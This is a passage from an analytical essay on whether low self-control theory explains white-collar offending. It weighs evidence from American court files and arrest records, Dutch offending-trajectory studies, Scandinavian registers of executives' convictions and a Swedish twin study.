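However, some of this apparent versatility may arise because the authorities detect some kinds of crime more often than others. In a made-up example, a man commits ten frauds and two burglaries. If each fraud carries a 2 per cent chance of arrest and each burglary a 20 per cent chance, he can expect 0.2 arrests for fraud and 0.4 for burglary. His record would probably make him look more like a burglar, even though five-sixths of his crimes were frauds. Weisburd and colleagues expected official records to understate white-collar crime more than common crime. Prosecutors may choose a civil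 case over a criminal one, and a land fraud that goes on for years may lead to a single arrest. But the researchers suspected that the bias was modest in their sample, because few of its crimes were long and complex.

### Three routes to the same offence

Benson and Moore thought Gottfredson and Hirschi had been wrong to dismiss motives. In the general theory of crime, nearly everyone would like easy money, and offenders differ from other people in how well they restrain themselves. Benson and Moore suggested instead that people come to white-collar crime by different routes, depending on their level of self-control. Those with little self-control take whatever opportunities turn up, as the theory says. Those with a lot may break the law in a calculated way to get ahead. People in between normally obey the law but may break it when their circumstances change, for instance when they are about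 to lose a business.

Benson and Simpson describe a man who seems to have taken the middle route. He ran a small construction firm and got involved in cheque kiting, writing cheques between bank accounts to spend money that is not there. He told Benson that he had to either close immediately or find some other way to stay open, and he compared the firm to a dying patient: "You are going to try to keep him alive." He admitted he would probably have done the same given time to think it over.

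That admission is evidence against simple impulsiveness, although a convicted man has reasons to present his crime as a rescue. More importantly, his self-control presumably did not weaken in the same month that his finances collapsed. If he had been honest until then, the change in his situation, not his character, explains the timing of the crime.

Gottfredson and Hirschi could answer that many owners close a failing firm without cheating anyone, and that those who cheat have less self-control. Testing this would again require comparing people in the same position, in this case owners of failing firms who cheated and owners who stayed honest, but court files include only those who cheated.

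The calculated route to crime is even harder to judge from these data. Price-fixers are the obvious candidates for it, but Benson and Moore's sample included no antitrust or securities offenders. Many of the convicted bribers and embezzlers in the sample had clean records, which is consistent with high self-control but also with average self-control and a period of personal difficulty.

### What a job makes possible

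Benson and Simpson explain the differences between offences mainly by opportunity. They start from a standard idea in criminology, that a crime needs an attractive target and the absence of anyone or anything able to protect it. A burglar has to get into a house where he has no right to be. A doctor can bill Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, from her own office for treatment she never gave. Unlike the burglar, she has legitimate access through her job, commits the crime at a distance from her victim, and submits a false claim that looks like her honest ones.

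This account explains the Yale table well. Price-fixing requires a senior post in a fairly large company, and in the 1970s nearly everyone in such posts was a middle-aged white man. Bank embezzlement requires only a job handling money, and women often worked as tellers. Women made up 45 per cent of the embezzlers but less than 1 per cent of the antitrust offenders. Braithwaite cites a reanalysis of the Yale files by the criminologist Kathleen Daly, who found that 14 per cent of the men's cases involved charges against a company, compared with 1 per cent of the women's.

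The bank embezzlers were 31 on average, almost the same age as the common offenders. This could also lend some support to Hirschi and Gottfredson's theory, since it suggests that business criminals are young when the opportunity comes early. But the embezzlers may have been young simply because tellers are, and the files do not give the number of thefts per teller at each age.

In their general theory of crime, Gottfredson and Hirschi also hold that crime needs an opportunity, so the disagreement is about what counts as one. Benson and Simpson criticise them for treating a car with its key in the ignition as equally tempting to everybody. They imagine an impulsive man, late for a date, who will quite likely steal such a car if he has none, but who has much less reason to if he drove there in his own, although he is just as impulsive. They make the same point about executives with their question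 about Enron.

Opportunity is better at explaining which crimes people commit than which people commit them. It explains why the price-fixers were company officers, but most company officers had similar opportunities and no conviction. The antitrust offenders' clean record does not favour either account, because few earlier convictions would be expected under both. Benson and Simpson can say that only respectable men get the chance to fix prices, and Hirschi and Gottfredson can say that senior jobs go to people with self-control.

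### Cases that never reach a criminal court

These findings concern only people whom the authorities caught and chose to prosecute. Benson and Simpson give the example of two bank employees who embezzle, a vice-president and a teller. The bank quietly dismisses the vice-president, because customers would not want to keep their money in a bank run by criminals, but it reports the teller to the prosecutor. Only the teller could appear in the Yale sample. A researcher who studied many such prosecutions might conclude that embezzlers are mostly junior, young and badly paid.

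There is some evidence of this sorting. Susan Shapiro, a member of the Yale group, studied the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. She found that a suspect's status and position in an organisation affected whether the commission referred the case for prosecution or dealt with it through its own proceedings. People accused of less serious violations were more likely to end up in court.

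Other evidence suggests a smaller bias. Kenneth Mann, who interviewed defence lawyers for the Yale project, found that suspects who went free had usually done much the same things as defendants who went to trial, and that the difference lay in small variations in the evidence. Some prosecutors like to prosecute famous defendants. Braithwaite reports that judges in the Yale districts were more likely to imprison offenders of higher status, even after the researchers allowed for the seriousness of the crime. That makes favouritism in sentencing look unlikely, but sentencing records cannot show how many powerful people never came before a judge.

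The two federal studies agree closely where they overlap. Tax offenders averaged 47 years old in the Yale sample and 48 in Forst and Rhodes's, and bank embezzlers averaged 31 and 30. This agreement suggests that the choice of districts did not skew the results much. It doesn't show whether prosecuted offenders resemble those who were never prosecuted, because both studies took their cases from the same court system in the same decade and left out anyone who was not prosecuted.

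The typical offender's age can differ greatly depending on the source of the cases. For an undergraduate thesis, *Creating an Age-Crime Curve for Embezzlers*, Ricciardone (2023) searched an online collection of court decisions and found 79 convicted embezzlers. Their median age was 46, about fifteen years above the Yale average for bank embezzlers. The comparison is rough because the sample is small, includes embezzlers of all kinds and comes from a much later period. But published decisions probably involve larger or more disputed cases than a teller's guilty plea, and that alone could raise the age.

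Who is convicted also depends on how crimes are detected. In the Yale data, victims or employers detected three-quarters of the bank embezzlers, while routine audits or active investigations caught 80 per cent of the tax offenders. Antitrust cases depended much more than the others on informants. A cartel whose members all keep quiet may therefore never come to light, and patient, careful people are good at keeping quiet. The price-fixers in the files may be less disciplined than the ones who escaped. If so, their orderly lives are even stronger evidence against the low self-control theory. However, the police may have been readier to overlook a company director's drunken driving than a labourer's, in which case some of the clean records omit offences.

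The people who run organisations are probably the largest group missing from the court files. The offender used an organisation to commit the crime in only 7.5 per cent of the Yale bank embezzlement cases. In the rest, individuals stole from their employers. Braithwaite points out that while the Yale researchers were analysing these files in the 1980s, the operators of American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent money for homes, were using their own institutions to steal unprecedented sums.

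## Arrest records followed over offenders' lives

A presentence report covers an offender's life only up to sentencing, so it can't show whether someone with a clean record went on to commit more crimes. To find out, Weisburd and colleagues traced members of the Yale sample through FBI records up to 1990, more than ten years after their convictions. Judges and criminologists had generally assumed that white-collar criminals offend only once. The Yale group had believed this too, so it had recorded little about earlier crimes beyond the number of arrests and the most serious charge.

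### Who is missing from the FBI records

The FBI keeps a list of each person's known arrests, called a rap sheet. Weisburd and colleagues counted arrests rather than convictions because an arrest comes closer in time to the crime and because some guilty people escape conviction. Senior researchers checked every sheet, since several agencies sometimes logged the same crime separately. The team also looked up deaths in a national index, because offenders who had died could otherwise be mistaken for offenders who had reformed. About 14 per cent of the sample had died by 1990.

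The FBI found no rap sheet for about three people in ten, even after repeated requests. It was supposed to delete the records of people who had died or passed the age of 80, but did so inconsistently. In the researchers' statistical model, ten extra years of age multiplied the odds of a missing record by about 1.8, while each earlier arrest cut them by about 12 per cent. Records were also more likely to be missing for people who had avoided prison. The 993 people who remained were therefore younger and more often in trouble than the full sample, so the study probably overstates the share of repeat offenders.

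The rap sheets also err in the opposite direction, by omitting arrests. Probation officers had found an earlier arrest for 43 per cent of these people, but the FBI listed one for only 32 per cent. Most of the missing arrests were for minor matters such as traffic violations, bad cheques and unpaid child support. Their omission has little effect on the count of serious criminals in the sample, but it matters more for low self-control theory, because writing a bad cheque means taking something now and facing the consequences later.

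### One arrest or many

Just over half of the 993 people had a single arrest, the one for their criterion offence (the conviction that brought them into the study). The other 480 were repeat offenders. Of these, 162 had all their other arrests before the criterion offence, 112 had them all afterwards and 185 had some on each side, while the order was unclear for 21. So 297 people, or 30 per cent of the sample, had been arrested again by 1990.

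The table uses figures from Weisburd and colleagues to compare people by their total number of arrests. All the details except age at first arrest describe their lives around the time of the criterion offence.

| | One arrest | Two | Three to five | Six or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 513 | 155 | 166 | 159 |
| Share of the sample | 51.7% | 15.6% | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| Mean age at first arrest | 40.9 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 23.7 |
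| Owned their home | 54.9% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 21.7% |
| Worked steadily for five years | 62.6% | 59.5% | 44.2% | 29.6% |
| Married, and only once | 69.2% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 40.9% |
| Drug problem | 6.0% | 10.3% | 13.9% | 26.4% |
| Alcohol problem | 3.7% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 10.7% |

The gap of seventeen years in age at first arrest is the weakest evidence here that these are different sorts of people, because someone with six arrests has six chances for one of them to come early. If arrests fell at random between the ages of 20 and 60, a single arrest would come at 40 on average, the first of two at about 33, the first of four at 28 and the first of eight at about 24. The real figures are very close to these, so an early first arrest among the most arrested people is evidence of little beyond their having many arrests.

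The other rows do not have this problem, and they fit the theory fairly well. Steady work, marriage and home ownership become less common as arrests increase, and drug problems become more common. The change is gradual, as one would expect if self-control is a matter of degree. But part of the pattern may have other causes. An arrest record makes it harder to get a job or a mortgage, a probation officer may ask more about drugs when the defendant has a long record, and the comparison does not adjust for age.

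The people arrested most often were also versatile. Of the 159 with six or more arrests, 117 had been arrested for another white-collar crime, 64 for a violent crime and 56 for a drug crime. Among the 155 people with two arrests, only 17 had been arrested for a violent crime and seven for a drug crime.

Weisburd and colleagues thought that many of these second arrests were close to chance encounters with the police. One price-fixer convicted in 1977 had a drink-driving arrest from 1974 and an otherwise orderly life, and they saw no pattern of deviance in his record. Gottfredson and Hirschi might well see one, since their list of analogous acts includes both reckless driving and heavy drinking. One drink-driving arrest cannot settle this, because plenty of honest businessmen also drove drunk in 1974, and we would need to know how many.

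### Four types of offender

The researchers reread the presentence reports to understand why people with settled lives had broken the law, and they described four types of offender.

Crisis responders commit a crime to get out of trouble. One bank teller embezzled $1,200 when her family was facing eviction. She had married at 15, had four children and had not finished high school, but her marriage had lasted. The researchers found no other time when she had responded to a crisis in a similar way. Other crisis responders owned businesses that were about to fail.

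Opportunity takers give in to an unusual chance even though they are not in trouble. One man had worked as a post office clerk for eighteen years and became a full-time stock trader when his workplace closed. The market was booming, everyone around him seemed to be getting rich, and following their advice led him into securities crime. He told the court that he was making money for his family for the first time in his life.

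Opportunity seekers look for chances to offend or create them. One, an engineering graduate, ran a fraudulent investment scheme from his home and took $425,000 from 62 people. He paid them no interest but sent regular statements so that they would not worry. He already had a civil violation for issuing securities without a permit, and three arrests for grand theft followed in the early 1980s.

Deviance seekers commit white-collar crimes as part of a generally disorderly life. One man convicted of mail fraud was arrested twelve times between 1966 and 1988, on charges including forgery, aggravated arson, a weapons offence and distributing cocaine. His family said he had a serious drinking problem.

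Only the deviance seekers clearly fit low self-control theory, as Weisburd and colleagues say. They knew Gottfredson and Hirschi's book and describe this group in its terms, as people who cannot delay gratification. Weisburd and Waring (2001) call the same group "stereotypical criminals" in the book that grew out of the project.

The opportunity seekers are the hardest group for the theory to explain. They offend repeatedly, so a passing crisis does not explain their crimes, yet the researchers credited them with a good deal of self-control. The engineer had finished a degree, set up companies and kept up a correspondence with 62 victims. He might still count as low in self-control under Hirschi's later definition, but his file is at least as consistent with his having considered arrest and decided the money was worth the risk.

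Price-fixers are hard to place anywhere in this scheme. Weisburd and colleagues put several of them among the opportunity takers because these offenders described their conduct as ordinary business. One was a manager convicted of fixing the price of reinforcing steel, who denied knowing of any conspiracy. According to the probation officer, he had used his company's market power to coordinate the cartel and keep its members in line. This account suggests that he organized the crime rather than being carried away by an opportunity, and putting him in the same category as the postal clerk obscures that difference.

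### How far to trust the types

The types depend on what offenders said shortly before sentencing, when all of them had a reason to present themselves as decent people in a difficult situation. A land promoter convicted of mail fraud, for example, insisted that circumstances had forced him to choose between raising money improperly and losing his business. The researchers knew such statements were self-serving but believed many of them, because the probation officers often did and no later arrests contradicted them.

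Opportunity seekers told much the same stories as crisis responders, and one of the main differences was that the probation officer did not believe the opportunity seekers. The officer had usually seen the defendant's record before deciding whether to believe him. If the record made the officer suspicious, and that suspicion helped the researchers choose the defendant's type, the types cannot be independent evidence that people with different records have different characters. The 1993 report also omits the number of people in each type.

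An offender with a short arrest record may still have led a disorderly life. One young man with a single arrest had stolen $250,000 worth of securities and bonds from the bank where he worked in the mail room. He was 19 and due to inherit $250,000 at 21. His school had already suspended him for stealing cheques and mail from other students. He is one of the study's clearest examples of a preference for immediate gains, but he appears in the table among the people with one arrest.

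In *Crimes of Crisis and Opportunity*, a chapter of their book, Weisburd and Waring (2001) asked whether people with few arrests were impulsive and short-sighted or much like law-abiding people in similar circumstances. They emphasized the immediate situation, which can lead otherwise conventional people to break the law. But the study, like the original court files, included no law-abiding people for comparison, so it cannot settle the question.

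### Prison and reoffending

Judges sentenced about half of the 993 people to prison, and Weisburd and colleagues used the long follow-up to examine whether prison had stopped them from offending again. Because judges tend to imprison people with worse records, the researchers compared people who went to prison with people who didn't but had a similar chance of being sent there. They estimated that chance from facts such as the money lost, the complexity of the crime and the number of earlier arrests.

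| Estimated chance of prison | New offence recorded, prison sentence | New offence recorded, no prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 30.8% | 26.5% |
| 40% to 60% | 40.6% | 27.9% |
| Over 60% | 39.9% | 37.0% |

In every row, the people sentenced to prison did a little worse. The differences were not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for deaths and for offences that might come after 1990, so they concluded that prison had neither deterred these offenders nor clearly made them worse. Judges may also have noticed warning signs that the estimates left out, which would make prison look less effective than it was. More than half of the sentences of known length were for six months or less, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a five-year sentence.

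Everyone in this comparison had already been arrested and convicted, so the figures show only what a prison sentence adds to that. They do not show that white-collar offenders cannot be deterred. The shame and the lost job may have been enough to deter the bank teller. A deviance seeker may ignore a punishment that is years away. The researchers suggested that opportunity seekers might reasonably conclude that crime is still worthwhile, much as a patient manager would if the chance of detection were 5 per cent. Under all three explanations, a few months in prison would change little, so we cannot tell from this result which is right.

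It also does not show whether the threat of prison deters managers who have never offended. People who plan ahead and have careers to lose should be the most likely to respond to a distant penalty.

Earlier arrests, drug use, being male and being unmarried predicted a new offence, as they do in research on street crime. People who had paid a fine also went longer without reoffending, but the researchers doubted that the fines were the cause, because judges tended to fine people who looked stable and able to pay.

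The effect of earlier arrests faded, and in the researchers' model it had almost disappeared after about eighty months. This is compatible with the theory, which treats self-control as a lasting trait. The most crime-prone people in each group drop out of the comparison as soon as they reoffend, and those who are left become more alike, so the effect would probably fade even if nobody's self-control had changed.

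### Offending curves in America and the Netherlands

Later researchers could group offenders more systematically than by reading their files. A group-based trajectory model fits a small number of curves to people's records over many years, describing how often they offended and when. It then estimates which curve each person most probably followed.

In *Developmental Trajectories of White-Collar Crime*, Piquero and Weisburd (2009) applied this method to 968 people from the same American sample, using the years after the offence that put them in it. They classed 71 per cent as low-rate offenders, 25 per cent as intermittent and 5 per cent as persistent. The intermittent group was larger than Weisburd and Waring had supposed, mainly because fewer people belonged with the most active offenders. However, the curves began at conviction, whether the person was 25 or 60, so they show little about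 how offending changes with age.

Dutch records solve that problem because they begin at 12, the age of criminal responsibility. *Criminal Trajectories of White-collar Offenders* (Van Onna and colleagues, 2014) examined 644 people prosecuted for white-collar crime. Most of the cases came from a special prosecution unit and were serious and complex, so this sample is probably closer to Sutherland's idea of a white-collar criminal than the Yale sample was.

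The offenders fell into four groups. The two largest, with 39 per cent each, had started offending as adults. Members of one committed their first street crime at 43 on average and members of the other at about 25, and in both groups white-collar crime followed some years later. The remaining 22 per cent had started in adolescence and comprised a persistent group (18 per cent) and a small group of stereotypical offenders (4 per cent), whose street crimes outnumbered their white-collar crimes by about four to one. The records stopped at the prosecution, so they don't show who later gave up crime.

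A broader Dutch sample looks very different. Van der Geest, Weisburd and Blokland (2017), in *Developmental trajectories of offenders convicted of fraud*, took 4,595 people who had a criminal case of any kind in 1977 and selected the 1,160 who were convicted of fraud at some point in their lives. They followed these people's convictions from age 12 to 50 and found five groups.

| Group | People | Share | Age at first serious crime | Age at first fraud | Serious convictions by 50 | Of which fraud |
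|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sporadic | 542 | 46.7% | 24.6 | 31.6 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Young adult | 273 | 23.5% | 16.9 | 25.5 | 16.1 | 2.0 |
| Low-frequency persistent | 181 | 15.6% | 18.6 | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Late-desisting | 107 | 9.2% | 15.6 | 25.6 | 45.6 | 3.3 |
| Persistent | 57 | 4.9% | 17.4 | 27.2 | 71.3 | 3.7 |

Even the sporadic offenders averaged more than twice as many convictions for other serious crimes as for fraud. This strongly supports the theory's claim that offenders are versatile. But the frauds were mostly forgery, embezzlement and swindling, and many required no particular job. Like the American arrest figures, the finding applies to people who commit fraud in general and is much weaker evidence about executives.

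The sampling also favoured frequent offenders. Someone whose only crime was a fraud in 1985 could not enter the study, because he had no case in 1977, while someone with seventy convictions would almost certainly have had one. Van der Geest and colleagues acknowledge that this may help explain why their sporadic group was so much smaller than the low-rate group in America.

Within fraud, offenders did tend to repeat the same type of offence. When someone with a forgery conviction committed another fraud, it was forgery again in 355 of 515 cases. If the earlier offence had made no difference, about 241 would have been forgeries. On the study's scale, which runs from 0 (no specialisation) to 1 (complete specialisation), this comes to 0.42. So these offenders moved freely between fraud and theft but often stuck to one kind of fraud, perhaps because they had learned how to do it.

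Van Onna and colleagues describe their groups as an approximation to something continuous. A trajectory model would divide people into low, middle and high offenders even if they differed only in the amount of one trait. Finding three, four or five groups therefore does not show that crime has that many causes, and it is no evidence against Gottfredson and Hirschi.

The shape of the curves is a better test. If offending declines with age in everyone, the groups should rise and fall together, and only the height of the curves should differ. In the Dutch fraud cohort, the late-desisting and persistent offenders followed similar paths in their youth and then separated at around 30. The persistent group was still offending at a high rate in its forties. This counts only moderately against the theory, because the model sorts people by their whole record, including when they offended, and will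 therefore produce groups that offended at different times.

### What a late first arrest means

Piquero and Weisburd report from the 2001 book that the average age across the whole American sample was 35 at first arrest and 43 at last arrest. Common criminals are typically first arrested as teenagers and seldom offend after 30. This difference is a serious difficulty for a theory in which self-control forms in childhood and changes little afterwards. A man with too little self-control at 41 presumably also had too little at 17, when most people with the same weakness were getting into trouble. His record could mean that the police caught him late, that he got the opportunity late, or that he really did start late.

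Because fraud can go undetected for years, lifelong fraudsters could leave much the same arrest records as respectable people who offended once. If people each committed one fraud a year from the age of 20 until 60, with a 2 per cent chance of arrest each time, nearly half would never be arrested. The others would first be arrested at about 37 on average, and if they continued at the same rate, about 21 per cent of them would be arrested again within twelve years. In the real sample, the criterion offence was the first recorded arrest for 625 people, of whom 112 (18 per cent) were arrested again by 1990.

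That doesn't make it likely that there are many such fraudsters. A 2 per cent risk of being caught may be realistic for someone padding invoices in his own firm, but banks usually discover cash stolen by a teller much sooner. The cleaner record after conviction is also ambiguous, since a dismissed teller no longer has access to the bank's cash.

Surveys that ask people about their own offending don't depend on arrests. Morris and El Sayed (2013), in *Development of Self-Reported White-Collar Offending*, used an American survey of people first interviewed between the ages of 11 and 17. According to van der Geest and colleagues, they analysed 220 people who had admitted a white-collar offence in at least one of seven interviews. Their model divided these people into six groups, all of which offended intermittently. Some people evidently commit such offences before they reach middle age or get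 a management job. But the survey had a nine-year gap between two of its later interviews, when many people's behaviour was changing, and a general sample of teenagers is unlikely to contain many future executives.

The evidence for late opportunity is better, and it comes from people who were not respectable. In the Dutch fraud cohort, convictions for street crime peaked in late adolescence, while fraud convictions stayed on a plateau between about 23 and 35. Because these were the same people, their level of self-control cannot explain why they stole at 18 and forged at 30. Access to cheques, credit and other people's trust probably explains the change. Van Onna (2014), in *Patronen in de criminele ontwikkeling van fraudeurs*, an article on patterns in fraudsters' criminal development, explored the similar idea that white-collar offenders' general tendency towards deviance and risk-taking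 may combine with the opportunities they meet.

Gottfredson and Hirschi can accept all this, since opportunity is part of their theory. But a late opportunity for white-collar crime cannot explain a clean record before that opportunity arrives. A future finance director has no accounts to falsify at 17, but he can shoplift, drive recklessly or get into fights. If he has low self-control, he should do some of these things. The Dutch group whose first street crime came at 43 on average apparently did few of them, at least in ways that reached a prosecutor.

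School records provide a rough check on this for the American sample. Probation officers noted poor school performance for 10 per cent of the people with one arrest and 19 per cent of the repeat offenders, and trouble adjusting to school for 1 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts. But the figures for the one-arrest group are so low that either most of them were well-behaved children or the officers rarely asked middle-aged men about school.

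So some of them probably did start late. Piquero and Benson (2004), in *Specifying a Trajectory of Punctuated Situational Offending*, argued that theories of crime over the life course needed changing to fit white-collar offenders. The phrase "punctuated situational offending" suits the crisis responders well, because these offenders' lives look law-abiding except when a particular situation interrupts them. The teller's crisis explains the timing of her crime better than her character does, and the same is true of the builder who kited cheques to save his firm.

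The theory could still be right if late starters had always been a little more reckless than their colleagues in ways that never led to an arrest. They might have had more speeding fines or unpaid taxes. Arrest records alone cannot show this, so a later Dutch study matched white-collar offenders with controls from the general population.

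## Rule-breaking outside work: executives compared with their peers

Official registers can supply a comparison group of honest executives, which court files and prisons lack. Countries such as the Netherlands and Finland keep nationwide records of convictions, taxes and jobs, which researchers can link for each person. They can start with everyone who ran a company, pick out those who committed fraud and check whether this group also broke more rules in private life than the others did. Researchers who interview imprisoned managers have to recruit honest managers separately, and those who volunteer may be unusual.

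Behavior outside work is useful evidence because supervision at work can hide a careless person's habits, and a firm doesn't monitor how fast its finance director drives home. If the general theory of crime is right about executives, those who commit fraud should have more speeding fines than colleagues who don't.

### Taxes and traffic fines in the Netherlands

Van Onna, van der Geest and Denkers (2020), in *Rule-violating behaviour in white-collar offenders*, compared 637 white-collar offenders with a matched control group of 1,809 people. They defined white-collar crime as fraud committed in an occupational capacity or setting. This excludes people who use stolen chequebooks outside work, who complicate the American arrest statistics. For rule-breaking outside work, they looked at regulatory violations of income tax law and traffic law. An authority can generally punish such violations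 with a fine, without a criminal trial.

The offenders had significantly higher levels of both kinds of violation, even after the researchers adjusted for socio-demographic, crime and organisational characteristics. The same was true of offenders in high-trust positions. This is the most important result for the theory, because critics can't dismiss these people as petty cheats, and their employers had presumably chosen them partly for their reliability. They were less orderly than comparable people who had not offended, as Gottfredson and Hirschi would expect.

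A statistically significant difference can still be small. In a study of this size, the difference would be significant if 20 per cent of the controls and 24 per cent of the offenders had a traffic violation. A gap that small would still support a prediction about averages, but an employer could learn almost nothing about a particular applicant from traffic fines.

The average may also combine two kinds of offender. In *Criminal Trajectories of White-collar Offenders*, 22 per cent were frequent offenders and the rest were late starters. Suppose the controls and the late starters both average one traffic fine per person, and the frequent offenders average three. The offenders as a whole then average 1.44 fines, 44 per cent more than the controls, although more than three-quarters of them belong to a group that averages no more fines than the controls. The theory would then be right about only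 a minority of white-collar offenders.

Differences in opportunity also complicate the comparison. Someone who drives 40,000 kilometres a year will collect more fines than an equally careful person who drives 10,000, and a business owner with a complicated tax return has more tax rules to break than an employee whose employer deducts the tax. Adjusting for people's positions probably removes only part of this effect. A fraud investigation may also lead the tax office to examine the suspect's own returns more closely, which would raise the number of recorded violations even if behaviour did not differ. The traffic result is less vulnerable to this problem because speed cameras record drivers whether or not they are suspected of fraud.

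Van Onna and colleagues conclude that individual characteristics probably explain why the same people broke rules in different settings. This conclusion is reasonable and counts against the idea that white-collar offenders are ordinary people led astray by a bad firm. But low self-control is only one characteristic that could explain the pattern.

### American executives with legal records and expensive tastes

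Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, checked whether chief executives and chief financial officers had earlier legal infractions and whether they owned luxury goods, which the researchers treated as a sign of low frugality. Executives with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud, but the researchers found no relation between frugality and fraud.

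Some explanations of fraud predict that big spenders would cheat more too, either because they want more than they can afford or because they are impatient and would rather have a boat now than savings later. The result suggests that fraudulent executives stand out for their readiness to break rules rather than for their love of expensive things.

Luxury goods are a poor measure of low self-control among the rich, even though the theory links low self-control to immediate gratification. A chief executive who earns $5 million a year can buy a $200,000 car without serious later consequences. Buying it with money he needed for his mortgage would be a much better sign of low self-control.

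Davidson and colleagues found that chief executives who spent lavishly oversaw relatively loose controls, which give other employees more opportunity to commit fraud. A chief executive's spending may therefore be a warning about the company even when it is a poor guide to his own honesty.

All these people held similar jobs, but *Executives' Legal Records and Insider Trading Activities* (2016) compares executives who also worked at the same firms. Executives may legally trade their own company's shares, but not using important information that outsiders lack. Executives with a record of legal infractions made more profitable purchases and sales than their colleagues without one. Such unusually good timing is what one would expect from people who misuse inside information, although it does not prove a crime.

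Executives with records made significantly lower profits at firms with stronger governance and better information. They seem to have exploited their knowledge mainly where they could get away with it, as a patient manager with no moral objection to fraud would. Gottfredson and Hirschi could explain the same result by opportunity, and their theory accounts well for quick, easy gains such as selling shares the day before bad news comes out. So the study supports a link between private and professional misconduct, but it doesn't show whether these executives ignored the risk of punishment or judged it correctly.

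### Convictions among executives of Finnish listed companies

The University of Oulu's *One in five executives of Finnish publicly traded companies has a criminal conviction* describes a study of 2,201 chief executives and board members from 2000 to 2019, about 20 per cent of whom had a conviction. Most of the offences were traffic crimes, such as drunk driving or endangering traffic safety, but a few executives had convictions for sexual offences or for crimes against life and health. Only 8.8 per cent of the convictions led to prison, and the rest led to financial penalties.

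The Finnish researchers concluded that the convicted executives were more willing to take risks than the rest of the population. Although one in five executives had a conviction, it is not clear that executives as a group are unusual. The university's percentages imply that about 22 per cent of the male executives and 7 per cent of the female ones had a conviction. According to *Criminal convictions in Finland* (2025), published by NSfK, a Nordic research council for criminology, 22.8 per cent of Finnish men and 5.8 per cent of women had been convicted before they turned 30. Most executives have had many more years in which to acquire a record, so they may well be more law-abiding than other Finns. The theory predicts that people in jobs that select for self-control will be more law-abiding.

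The comparison is rough because the executives' records began only in 1977. A man who was 60 in 2000 was already 37 when they began, so any crimes from his youth are missing. The executives were about 39 on average when convicted, which the researchers took as a sign that youthful bad judgement was not to blame. But the missing records alone would raise that average, because the older men in the sample could not have had a recorded conviction in their youth.

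Convicted executives also spent longer working in listed companies than executives without convictions. The study counted convictions up to the end of each person's time as an executive, so those with longer careers had more time to be convicted. The difference is therefore not good evidence that a criminal record helps a career.

*Criminal convictions and risk taking* (Amir, Kallunki and Nilsson, 2014) examines whether these records predict anything about business, using Swedish listed companies whose directors or executives had been convicted or suspected of crimes. Companies with more of these people on the board, or with one as chief executive, had more volatile earnings and more write-offs of goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the assets acquired. A large write-off usually means the buyer paid too much.

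Paying too much for a company is legal, so weak respect for rules can't explain this result. A taste for risk or a habit of neglecting later consequences could explain it. However, volatile companies may attract bolder directors, in which case the directors' characters would not cause the volatility.

### Parents, spouses and financial crime

Jenni Kallunki and four colleagues used the Finnish registers to look for the origins of executives' crimes in their families. Their study covered about 76,000 senior executives at roughly 65,000 companies between 1995 and 2019, according to *Does financial wrongdoing run in the family?*, an account from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school of one of the five. That is little more than one executive per company, so most of the companies were probably small. Many of these executives were probably closer to the builder who kited cheques than to the heads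 of large corporations who interested Sutherland.

Prosecutors charged about three in every 1,000 executives with a financial crime each year. Executives whose parents had a history of financial misconduct were 153 per cent more likely to commit it. If their prosecution rate were higher than the average by the same proportion, about 7.6 in every 1,000 would be prosecuted each year, and more than 99 per cent would not. Most offending executives presumably had parents with no such history. Even if 5 per cent of all executives had a parent with a history of financial misconduct, those executives would make up only about 12 per cent of the offenders.

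The link persisted after the researchers allowed for executives' education, income, earlier offences and companies. They also interviewed police and prosecutors and thought it unlikely that the authorities had charged people simply because of what their parents did.

Gottfredson and Hirschi would expect some resemblance between parents and children, because they trace low self-control to poor supervision in childhood, and parents who break the law may supervise badly. But if a general trait were the whole explanation, a parent's drunken assault should predict a child's tax fraud about as well as a parent's tax fraud does. The Finnish researchers found that parents and children tended to commit the same category of offence. They took this as evidence that children learn particular kinds of crime from their parents rather than simply developing a general disregard for social norms, which is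 consistent with Sutherland's view.

Marriage provides some further evidence of learning. *Family background strongly linked to financial misconduct by corporate executives*, an account by the University of Oulu, reports that executives convicted of financial crimes were more likely than others to have a spouse who had also committed them, and that the likelihood of financial crime rose with the length of the relationship. If dishonest people merely tended to marry each other, the length of the relationship should make little difference. But couples who have been together longer have also had more time to get caught, and they often share their finances. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

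Their finding about punishment is harder to interpret. The link between parents' and children's crimes was about five times stronger when the parent had gone to prison than when they had only paid a fine. Wayne Landsman, one of the five researchers, suggests that parents who commit serious offences influence their children more, and that this outweighs any deterrent effect of seeing a parent punished. But these parents may also pass on more of whatever disposes people to crime, and losing a parent to prison can disrupt a childhood.

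Genes could explain part of the resemblance. *A Swedish national twin study of criminal behavior* (Kendler, Maes and colleagues, 2015) examined convictions from 1973 to 2011 among 21,603 pairs of twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people, so researchers attribute any extra similarity in identical twins' convictions to genes. Kendler and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in people's liability to be convicted of a crime. The environment that twins shared, such as their upbringing, accounted for another 27 per cent among men and 18 per cent among women.

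The estimates for white-collar convictions, which the researchers calculated only for men, were similar. About a third of the genetic effects on these convictions were specific to white-collar crime. This weakens the Finnish argument for learning, because genes may partly explain why a son resembles his father in committing fraud rather than assault.

The other two-thirds of the genetic effects also influenced other kinds of crime, as one would expect if a general trait caused much of white-collar offending. That trait could be low self-control, although a genetic contribution of 45 per cent is hard to reconcile with Gottfredson and Hirschi's view that self-control comes mainly from parental supervision. The twins were a cross-section of Swedes, so few of them can have been executives.

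### What the offenders have in common

Low self-control, an appetite for risk and weak respect for rules could each lead the same person to speed, neglect taxes and commit fraud. Three men might drive at 160 kilometres an hour for different reasons. One is late and hasn't thought about a fine, another enjoys the danger, and the third knows that the road has no cameras and sees nothing wrong with speeding. If the police stopped them, the traffic register would contain the same entry for all three, so it wouldn't show which trait led to the offence.

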